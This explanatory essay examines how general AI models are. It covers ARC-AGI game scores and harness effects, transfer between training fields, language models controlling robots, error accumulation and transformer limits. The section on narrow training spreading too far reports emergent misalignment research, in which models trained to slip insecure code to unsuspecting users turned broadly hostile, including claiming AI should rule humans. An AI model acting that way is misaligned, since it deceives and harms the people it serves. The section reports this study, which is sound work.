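The September results separate the effects of memory and reasoning effort. Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum under the standard harness, but stayed above 98% across the same range under the Provider Adapter. Constantin reports that it scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. On games it solved under both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and was about 3.7 times as fast. The best adapter run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best standard run.

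The same weights gained 37 points while using less computation, so this shortfall is one of software. It was in the outermost layer of the software, which can be fixed without retraining the model. Gemini 4 Argon gained almost 48 points in the same way. Faster chips might also have helped, but the standard harness would still have discarded the model's reasoning after each move.

### Small systems built for the puzzles

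The yearly competition gives more evidence on software because entrants have little computing power. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* has listed the budget for competition systems as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. In 2025 the best entry solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It used a network with four billion weights, which was trained on artificial puzzles and briefly retrained during the test. In December 2026 four teams passed 85%, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. Faisal reports that all the winning programs can run offline.

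The entrants' programming accounts for only part of the gain, because a team can start from an open model that somebody else trained at great expense, and the contest budget doesn't include that training. Other small systems avoid this problem because their makers trained them from scratch. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million weights, tiny by current standards, that learned only from ARC data. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one chip. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, partly because its designers built in the two-dimensional layout of a grid, but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. By December another small model trained from scratch, with 76 million weights, had reached 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

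Case and Danger went further and used no neural network. Their system, AlexNot, searches for short programs that reproduce the example grids. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035. Combined with the competition's 2025 winner, it scored 31.53% on the leaderboard, so the two methods seem to solve partly different puzzles.

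These systems are good evidence that better methods can replace a lot of computing power on this kind of problem. They also show that a specialised system can do well on a test of general intelligence. Cognizant's network can't translate a letter or write a program, and is about as specialised as Deep Blue, but it does well because its designers knew what the test would look like. A high ARC-AGI score is therefore evidence of generality only if the system wasn't built or trained for puzzles of that sort.

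### Did the general models practise too?

That condition is hard to check for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable. The hidden games should have been new to them, although the Foundation admits a small risk of leaks, since it has to send the games to a company's servers to test its model. Practice on similar games is a more serious worry. The Foundation published three games in July 2025 and 25 in March 2026, and a developer could have generated thousands of imitations for training. The Foundation counts this as a form of overfitting and tries to exclude systems prepared for its test, but it can't inspect the companies' training data.

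Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest in December with 72.56% on games that no company's servers had handled, so a leak is unlikely to explain good play in general. But the entry was built for the contest, so its score shows how much preparation can achieve, not what a model would do without it. Independent researchers can't easily settle the question either. For example, *Schema* (2026) tests an agent that learns games by writing programs, but only on the 25 public games, because the Foundation doesn't release the others for general academic use.

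Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, showed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beating a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game that came out after the model's training data ended. The model therefore could not have memorised solutions to that game. The result is weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar kinds of game, since a sequel usually has a lot in common with the original, which players had discussed online for years.

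Practice also can't explain the gap between the two harnesses, because the weights were the same in both. It probably explains part of the rise from below 1% to 81.2% under the standard harness. But practice on similar games would mostly teach a model how to explore, form a theory and test it. The model would still have to discover the rules and goal of each new game. The human testers had presumably played games before too.

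This matters a good deal for Chollet's definition, because he counts practice against a system, but it matters less for the simpler question of whether models can solve problems they have never met. Nobody has established how well a model could do on a hidden test in a format that its developers didn't know existed.

### What is left of the claim

Language models can now solve at least some kinds of problem they have never met. By September 2026 a model was working out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most of the people who tried them. In March it had still been reasonable to conclude from the evidence that models couldn't handle novelty, and their failures then looked like the ones critics had described.

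The games are novel only within limits. They mostly take people a few minutes, the screen is small, nothing happens until the player moves, and finishing a level is a clear sign of success. Someone starting an unfamiliar job has none of these conveniences. In its spring report the Foundation argued that reasoning models do well only where they already have plenty of knowledge and can get exact feedback. The later scores count against the claim about knowledge, since the games require so little of it, but the narrower claim that the models do well only with exact feedback still stands.

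Anyone who shares Chollet's definition can also accept the 100% score and still think that models learn inefficiently, because the score counts only moves. It leaves out money. Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, while the Foundation paid its human testers about $20 per game, including a session fee and $5 for each game they solved. The score also leaves out experience before the test, where the gap between models and people is far larger.

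The Foundation did not treat 99.9% as proof of AGI. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027, and Faisal reports that it will focus on tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

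## Does training in one field improve performance in others?

The ARC-AGI games test what a finished model can do with something unfamiliar. Generality also depends on what happens earlier, when a developer trains a model on one subject and its performance on others changes. Researchers call this change transfer. For a source task $A$ and a target task $B$, it is

$$T_{A \to B} = S_B(\text{with training on } A) - S_B(\text{without it})$$

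where $S_B$ is the score on $B$. Suppose a developer makes two copies of a model and gives one of them a course of mathematics problems. If that copy then scores 58% on a chemistry exam and the other scores 50%, the transfer from mathematics to chemistry is +8 points. If it scores 65% at summarising letters and the other scores 70%, the transfer is −5 points, which is negative transfer.

If training a model in one subject greatly improves its performance in distant subjects, that would support Epoch AI's "deep" explanation of why models' test scores rise together. An effect close to zero would support the "contingent" explanation instead.

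### Why transfer is hard to measure

Pretraining data cover most fields, so a large language model has usually been trained on the target subject before any experiment begins. If further training in mathematics raises its chemistry score, the model may have learned something that chemistry requires, or it may only have become better at using the chemistry it had already learned.

This may explain an odd result in *When Domains Interact* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on four fields. The model's mathematics scores improved whichever field it was trained on, but its logic and puzzle scores rose mainly when it was trained on those fields. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern across studies and attributes it to pretraining, which includes a lot of mathematics, code and science and much less abstract logic. When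 training in other fields easily improves a model's performance in one field, the model may already have had plenty of unused skill there.

Test format is also a problem, because almost any extra training can teach a raw model to stop rambling and give an answer the marking program can read. Ideally, the comparison copy would get an equal amount of training on something irrelevant, but few experiments do this.

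### How a skill can carry over

Training in one field can improve performance in another through shared features. A feature is an intermediate calculation inside a network, such as detecting an edge in a photograph. A network that learns to detect edges while sorting pictures of cats can reuse that calculation for pictures of dogs.

The effect of a single training step is easy to calculate. Let $g_A$ be the gradient for task $A$, a list of numbers showing how fast the error on $A$ rises as each weight rises. Training on $A$ moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction, and the error on $B$ changes by about

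$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\, (g_A \cdot g_B)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Take a network with two weights, $g_A = (3, 1)$ and $\eta = 0.01$. If $g_B = (2, -1)$, the product is 5 and the error on $B$ falls by 0.05, although nobody trained on $B$. If $g_B = (-1, 2)$, the product is −1 and the error rises by 0.01. Real networks have billions of weights, and the gradients change over thousands of steps, so researchers have to measure transfer by experiment.

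Earlier training can also make a model better at in-context learning, including learning from its own failures. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested this at Anthropic with TwinFlipper, a pinball-like game they invented so that no model could have encountered it before. The model controls flippers and tries to keep a ball in the air. Newer Claude models began about as badly as older ones but improved much more on later attempts. In another test, models had to plan a robot's whole walk from a map. Practice helped with a short L-shaped hallway, but neither of the two strongest Claude models ever finished a longer course, even after 20 practice runs.

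Developers can also train on many tasks at once, which favours features useful for several of them. *CrossTrace* (2026) describes MegaScience, a project that assembled 1.25 million examples from seven sciences. Models trained on the mixture outperformed corresponding models trained on a single field, and the larger models gained most. This pattern fits the idea that tasks compete for space inside a network, since a larger network has more room.

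### One network for many tasks

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. DeepMind used the same fairly general learning method for all three but trained a new network for each game. Each network was therefore narrow, and the chess network had no training in Go.

DeepMind's Gato, a transformer from 2022 with about 1.2 billion weights, used the same weights for 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them. A network could in principle learn 604 tasks without any of them helping the others, so DeepMind tested for transfer by holding back four tasks and later fine-tuning Gato on them. The earlier training helped in some cases, but on the Atari game Boxing a network trained from scratch did better.

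Robots provided a cleaner test. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Google researchers in 2023 took a language model that could also process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The resulting model, RT-2, took a camera image and an instruction as input and produced numbers for the position and rotation of a robot's gripper. Engineers call this kind of system a vision-language-action model.

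Later that year the Open X-Embodiment study pooled more than a million recorded robot movements from 22 kinds of robot. It tested a Google robot on skills that appeared in the data from a robot with a different body but not in its own. RT-2 succeeded about 27% of the time, and a version trained on the pooled data succeeded about 76% of the time. Leaving the other robot's data out of training lowered the second figure to about 43%, so by the formula above, that data contributed about 33 percentage points.

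Researchers have since tried to get the same benefit from videos of people, which are far more plentiful than recordings of robots. *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) explains that human bodies differ from robot bodies and that the videos usually lack labels suited to the robot's task. Some methods reconstruct the movement in three dimensions, while others train a network to predict the video's next frames.

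Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that training on a simple mixture of human and robot data could be enough for robots to learn from human videos. They tested robots in four kinds of situation that appeared only in the human videos. Adding the videos nearly doubled performance, but only when the model had already trained on a wide enough variety of scenes, tasks and robot bodies. Their analysis suggests that varied training leads the network to represent a human hand and a robot gripper in similar ways, which would explain why transfer depended on the breadth of earlier training.

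### Does mathematics help with anything else?

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of more than 20 open models that other developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that were good at mathematics had not carried their gains over to other fields. Those trained by reinforcement learning transferred their gains better than those trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions.

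The models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same set of mathematics problems. One copy was trained to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. Another wrote its own solutions and got a reward when the final answer was right. The table gives average scores on four tests in each group.

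| Tests | Base model | Imitated solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, coding, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions and everyday facts | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

A single planning test, ACPBench, accounts for much of the second row. The base model scored only 10.7 on it, and both trained copies scored above 65. Without that test, the row would read 36.6, 37.5 and 46.2, so reinforcement learning still helped but imitation barely did. The low starting score distorts the summary measure even more. Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index,

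$$\text{TI} = \frac{\text{average relative gain on other tests}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}} \times 100$$

and a second imitation model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, got 741.5 on it. Its mathematics had improved only slightly, while its planning score had risen from 10.7 to 69.3.

The training probably did damage the imitation model in the third row, which fell by 27 and 30 points on two tests. Its near-zero scores on the other two look more like the result of unreadable answers than of lost knowledge.

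Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran a similar experiment with two base models. They measured the same Qwen model at 54.3 on the planning test before any training, so the 10.7 probably reflected how Huan and colleagues ran the test. Their scores before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics give a much less tidy picture:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
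|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| PhD-level science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

After training on the same mathematics problems, Qwen improved on four of the five tests, while Gemma got worse on those four. Part of the reason may be that Gemma had little to transfer, since it gained only two points on a standard mathematics test and Qwen gained twelve. Whatever the reason, an experiment on one base model is weak evidence about models in general.

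Cheng and colleagues also trained a copy of Qwen on the same mathematics plus 5,000 coding problems, for the same number of steps. It scored 46.2 on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, compared with 33.1 for the copy trained only on mathematics. This seems to be positive transfer from code to mathematics, though there was only one training run of each kind.

### New skills or better habits?

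Cheng and colleagues explain these results by the strategies a model tends to choose. Reinforcement learning on mathematics makes some strategies more common and others rarer, and the new habits carry over to other subjects whether or not they suit them. In an idealised version of the theory, the chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new problem becomes

$$P_{\text{after}}(\text{works}) = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{favoured and works})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{favoured})}$$

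where "favoured" means that the training supports the strategy most for problems of this kind. Suppose a model faced with a scheduling problem tries algebra 50% of the time, exhaustive search 20% and working backwards 30%, and training has favoured algebra and search. If only search solves the problem, the chance of choosing well rises from 20% to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. If only working backwards solves it, the chance falls from 30% to zero.

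The models' written reasoning gives this some support. Across 240 questions, the Qwen model used an average of 3.24 distinct strategies per question before training and 2.66 after. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies in 16 answers, while the trained model used binary search in all 16 of its answers. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers followed a strategy that the base model had not used in its 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies may have been new, or just too rare to appear in 16 attempts.

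Letting a model try each problem 1,024 times gives a better idea of what it could already do. After training on mathematics alone, Qwen's success rate on programming contests rose from 19.7% to 25.8% for a single attempt, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts barely changed, from 63.1% to 63.7%. Mathematics seems to have made the model more reliable at programming it could already sometimes do. On BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved, the share solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%, so training can also make more problems solvable in a practical number of attempts.

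A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts isn't much use, so greater reliability is a real gain. But saying that the model became more reliable is a smaller claim than saying that mathematics taught it to program.

### Language models as robot drivers

Controlling a robot should be a hard test of transfer for a model that learned mostly from text and pictures. In July 2026 the results were poor. Berman and colleagues had language models steer a simulated robot arm through kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The best, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5% of the time. Understanding Robots reports 86% for MolmoAct, a specialised robot model, on the same family of tasks. Small aids helped the language models a lot. For example, Mythos Preview's success on a subset of the tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it could move a cursor over the camera image to identify the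 object at any point and its distance.

GPT-6 Astra did far better when it came out in September. In a test by the robotics evaluator Robocurve, it put a block in a bowl in 95% of attempts, compared with 5% for Claude Fable 5. On RoboLab-120, Nvidia's simulated test of robot arms, Astra scored 74.8% without any fine-tuning on robot data, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). The best specialised model on Nvidia's leaderboard scored 51.0%, and another system built around a language model has since reached 86.0%. Each of Astra's successes cost about $36 in computing fees. A simpler set-up cost about $2 and succeeded 66.3% of the time, but it paused for nearly 19 seconds before each decision, whereas specialised models respond in milliseconds.

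*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested nine language models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model controlled the robot by writing and running code, while a separate controller kept it balanced (Laurente-Ticong, *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*). The model got five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

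GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in all 40 attempts at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal without disturbing packages, but in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks. Across all nine models, five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry reached the washing machine. The models sometimes put a box on a shelf by pressing it between the robot's palms, but never by closing the fingers around it.

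### Transfer or prior exposure?

These scores could come from transfer or from robot material in the training data. OpenAI doesn't publish what Astra was trained on, and it has employed robotics researchers for years. Nvidia's testers did no fine-tuning, but that doesn't rule out earlier training on robot material by OpenAI. The G1 is a commercial product, so its documentation and other people's code for it may well have been in the training data.

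The pattern of failures still suggests transfer. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examined Astra's results on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. Astra did very well on tasks that required knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, and poorly on those that required precise movement. The best specialised robot models showed the opposite pattern. If Astra's skill came mainly from large amounts of robot practice, its results ought to be more like theirs. It seems to have gained arithmetic, programming and a better grasp of space from training in other fields. OpenAI had also demonstrated its grasp of space with three-dimensional models of houses and car transmissions.

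General knowledge and physical practice can lead to the same behaviour. In August the company Generalist tested GEN-1.5, a robot model that combines a language model with large amounts of physical data, by asking it to put a block in a bowl covered with a sheet of paper. The robot removed the paper first, without being told to. A day later Robocurve found that Claude Opus 5 could also do the task by controlling a robot directly, though it took seven minutes, compared with seven seconds for GEN-1.5.

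The humanoid scores also reflect some learning during practice, because the models kept their notes from it. The scores depend on the harness too. When Robocurve gave Astra controls that let it adjust speeds and send several commands at once, its success at standing three bottles upright rose from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, with the same weights. A robot with a newly invented body that no manual or video had described would be a better test of transfer, much as TwinFlipper was for simple control.

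### When narrow training spreads too far

Transfer can also be unwanted. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code without disclosing its security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give some hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming, including that AI should rule over humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

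For comparison, they also trained models on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a security lesson, and the wider change largely disappeared. The code was much the same in both sets, so bad code alone can't have caused the hostility. In the first set, the assistant was harming an unsuspecting user, and the models seem to have learned a general tendency to do harm along with the programming habit.

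In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied models that had gone wrong in this way. They compared the models' activations (the numbers that a network's units pass to one another) before and after fine-tuning. The changes on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with those on unrelated test prompts, as expected under the shared-features explanation. The damage varied between questions, and activations recorded before fine-tuning helped to predict which ones would get bad answers. Zhang and colleagues also varied the training schedule for one narrow task, but found no strong example of a model that learned the task equally well with less of the broad damage.

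## Is the limit in the design of the networks?

The experiments on transfer mostly compared ways of training a transformer. Some researchers think the transformer itself is the obstacle and that no training method will be enough. LeCun, who denies that any intelligence is general, also made a more specific complaint about language models in a 2023 slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model produces one token at a time and uses each one as input for the next.

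### Do errors pile up?

Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of being wrong, whatever happened before it. The probability that a run of $n$ tokens contains no error is then

$$P = (1-e)^n$$

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of having made no errors is 37% after 100 tokens and about 0.004% after 1,000. In 2026 Goldfeder and colleagues repeated the argument as a reason to look beyond language models, and wrote that the errors "diverge exponentially with prediction length".

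The arithmetic is right, but it gives the chance of a run with no errors, not the chance of a correct final answer. The two are equal only if no error can ever be repaired. Suppose instead that a model on the right track goes wrong with probability $e$ at each step, and that a model on the wrong track notices and recovers with probability $r$. In a long run, the share of time it spends on the right track settles at

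$$\frac{r}{e+r}$$

If $e$ is 1% and $r$ is 20%, the share is about 95%, and it stays there however long the run gets.

The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that a transformer uses its earlier output as input, and cites evidence that error rates fall at some points in a text. But using earlier output can also make errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each with a number beside it. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of those answering without written reasoning, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

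The researchers then inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more they inserted, the more new mistakes the models made at turn 100, and larger models had the same problem. A model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text may continue an error-filled text with more errors. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

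Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while large models that answered without any written reasoning failed beyond about six. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would be making roughly one error in 10,000 steps.

Even on LeCun's assumptions, small improvements in accuracy allow much longer runs. If each step is right with probability $p$, the longest run that succeeds half the time is about $\ln(0.5)/\ln(p)$ steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. The formula therefore sets no fixed limit on length, though longer runs require rarer errors. Sinha and colleagues cite METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, which found in 2025 that the length of software task the best models could finish half the time was doubling every seven months.

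People can also build the correction into the harness. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take $2^{20}-1$ moves, a little over a million. The system gave each move to a fresh copy of a model and had copies vote until one answer was $k$ votes ahead. If a single vote is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong votes agree with each other, the wrong answer wins with probability

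$$\frac{(1-p)^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

With $p$ at 99% and $k$ at 4, the chance of a wrong move is about one in 100 million, so a million moves would go perfectly about 99% of the time. Without voting, the chance of a perfect run would be about $10^{-4577}$. The real system completed the puzzle without an error. However, the researchers had divided the work into single moves beforehand, and few jobs can be divided so neatly.

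Proving the Riemann hypothesis was less orderly, but Lean could catch each error. Long tasks without such a check are riskier. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful baseline, not an established law. It concludes that long runs tend either to go well or to veer catastrophically off course, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which. This is a serious practical problem, but it differs from the steady decay that LeCun's formula describes.

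### How much can a transformer compute in one pass?

A second argument is about how much work a transformer can do before it produces a token. The network has a fixed number of layers, and the calculation goes through each layer once. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) illustrates the limit with a list of swaps. Five balls start in a row, numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Swapping the balls in places 1 and 3 gives 3, 2, 1, 4, 5. Swapping those in places 3 and 5 then gives 3, 2, 5, 4, 1, and swapping those in places 4 and 2 gives 3, 4, 5, 2, 1. Ball 5 ends up in place 3. With the first two swaps in the opposite order, it would have ended up in place 1.

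A person solves this by tracking the row one swap at a time. Each layer of a transformer processes all the swaps at once. The network can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs in the first layer, pairs into fours in the second, and so on. A list of 1,024 swaps then needs ten layers, and a list of a million needs 20. A network with a fixed number of layers therefore can't use this method on lists beyond a certain length.

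A cleverer method might exist, because one layer can combine information from many places at once. One exists for a light switch, because the order of the flips doesn't matter. To find out whether the light is on after 1,000 instructions, a network only has to count the flips and check whether the total is odd. Nobody has found a similar shortcut for five balls. Everything a transformer can do in one pass belongs to $TC^0$, the class of problems that a fixed number of highly parallel layers can solve. The five-ball problem is among the hardest in the class $NC^1$, which most theorists believe is larger than $TC^0$, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no setting of the weights lets a transformer of fixed depth solve the problem for lists of every length.

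Written reasoning removes this particular limit. A model can write down the row after every swap, and each new row depends only on the last row and the next swap. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much the written steps add for an input of length $n$:

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $TC^0$ |
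| About $\log n$ | At most slightly more |
| About $n$ | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can, including the five-ball problem |
| Up to any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly what an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of $n$ |

The last row covers nearly everything considered practical to compute. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that however many steps a transformer has, slightly more, say $n^{1.01}$ instead of $n$, would let it solve some problem it couldn't solve before. Theorists have known since the 1960s that ordinary computers gain from extra time in a similar way, so needing more steps for harder problems isn't a weakness peculiar to transformers.

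These theorems show what a transformer could compute with ideal weights, but they don't establish that training will find those weights. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that the number of steps may be too large in practice. The results also depend on the mathematical model of a transformer. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that small choices, such as how precisely the network stores its numbers, can change what it can compute. Still, today's reasoning models aren't bound by the one-pass limit, because they don't have to answer in a single pass.

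### Adding depth and memory

The one-pass limit has nevertheless led to new designs. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a transformer can solve problems like the five balls if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Doubling the input's length then requires only a fixed number of extra layers. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes models that get the extra depth by applying the same layers repeatedly, which adds computation without adding weights.

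Another option is a recurrent network, which reads tokens in order and updates an internal state after each one. It can keep the current row of balls in that state, and Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal found that a single recurrent layer could learn a close relative of the five-ball problem. But a state of fixed size can't hold every detail of a long text, so recurrent networks are bad at copying and exact recall, which transformers do well. The researchers also proved that some popular modern versions, including Mamba, have much the same limit as a transformer because their state updates are so simple.

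In Walker and Lyons' *Chess-World-Model* (2026), models were given the moves of real chess games and had to output the exact board position. Recurrent models did much better than a transformer, but all the networks were tiny, with about three or eight million weights each.

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI made a much larger comparison in *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026). They took the design of Olmo 3, a transformer with seven billion weights, and replaced three quarters of its layers with recurrent ones. They kept the training as similar as they could. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, the test of exam questions, with 49% fewer training tokens. On a test of finding information in texts of 64,000 tokens, it scored 85.0, against 70.9 for Olmo 3. About eight points of that gap came from a different method of adapting the model to long texts, which the researchers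 did not try on Olmo 3. The hybrid did slightly worse on a coding test that the developers had held back.

This is good evidence that a network's design affects how much data it needs, but not that transformers have reached their limit, since Olmo 3 reached the same MMLU score with about twice the data. It is unclear why a network that can track balls should be better at exam questions. The researchers argue mathematically that extra computing power can speed up learning even on unrelated tasks, but that explanation is newer and less tested than the result.

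### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Critics also say that transformers are bad at combining steps they already know. The most famous evidence is from Apple, where *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made steadily harder. These included the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat and nobody may be left with someone else's partner unless their own partner is there.

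On easy puzzles, models without written reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds solved almost none of the hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. As they approached that point, they wrote less reasoning, although they had room to write much more. Giving them the correct method in the prompt did not help.

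*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, replied within days. Its best point was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so Apple had marked models down for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen also pointed out that long Hanoi solutions exceed the models' output limit of 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens a move, 13 disks take some 82,000. When Lawsen asked models to write a short program that solves 15 disks instead of listing the moves, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

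Apple's revised version drops River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but the main finding still holds. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, which is far below the limit. The models typically made their first mistake around move 40. Lawsen suggested that they were choosing to stop early, but that can't explain a wrong move in the middle. The programs aren't strong evidence either, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses and the models had probably seen many solutions.

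The meaning of the failures is less clear. Shojaee and colleagues saw the models' failure to benefit from being given a method as a sign of limited reasoning. Sinha and colleagues draw almost the opposite conclusion from the same behaviour. They conclude that a model that makes dozens of correct moves has the right method but makes mistakes in carrying it out. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports their view. It tested models on the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks' labels shuffled so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy collapsed as before, but it followed the curve expected from an accumulation of small random errors.

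That explanation doesn't work for River Crossing. Models failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves, and often went wrong by about the fourth move. Apple's researchers suspect that such puzzles are rare on the web. If so, the models of early 2025 did have trouble combining familiar rules into an unfamiliar plan. The replies to Apple's paper did least to answer this part of it.

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested newer models on problems that the models cannot have memorised. Each problem has a hidden rule built from many small terms. Each term checks whether three particular switches out of 12 are all on, and the rule's output depends on whether the number of active terms that pass this check is odd or even. A model receives the terms found so far and 32 examples. It has to cancel the effect of the known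 terms in each example and then identify the next term. With 127 known terms, about half of them active in any example, cancelling their effect takes roughly 2,000 easy checks across the 32 examples.

| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | Claude Opus 4.8, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
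| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

The models could write out their reasoning in every case, so the one-pass limit doesn't explain these failures. The models could evidently work out the method, because they could write a program that carried it out. In a follow-up with smaller models, the researchers left a working program in the prompt but stopped letting the models run it, and accuracy fell to almost zero. So the weakness Apple found persisted into the summer of 2026 for long, exact work done entirely in text. But it nearly disappears when a model can run its own code, as most models doing real work now can.

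### Predicting the world instead of text

LeCun's other main objection is that language models lack a good model of the physical world. A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions, so a system can try out a plan before acting on it. Video seems a natural source of such knowledge, but predicting every pixel is wasteful, and Goldfeder and colleagues point out that pixels are not the same as the state of the world. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind, and a robot walking past doesn't need to.

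LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. During training, a program hides part of a video. An encoder network turns the visible part, $x$, into a list of numbers, $f(x)$, that summarises its content. A second encoder does the same for the hidden part, $y$, and gives $\bar f(y)$. A third network, the predictor $g$, takes the summary of the visible part and some information $z$ about what is missing, such as its place in the video. It then tries to guess the other summary. Training reduces the distance between the guess and the target:

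$$L = \lVert\, g(f(x), z) - \bar f(y) \,\rVert$$

The encoders can omit the leaves, because a detail missing from the summaries doesn't count as an error. But the networks could then reach a perfect score by giving every video the same summary. Developers prevent this in several ways. In V-JEPA, the video version, the second encoder's weights are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's, and training never adjusts them directly.

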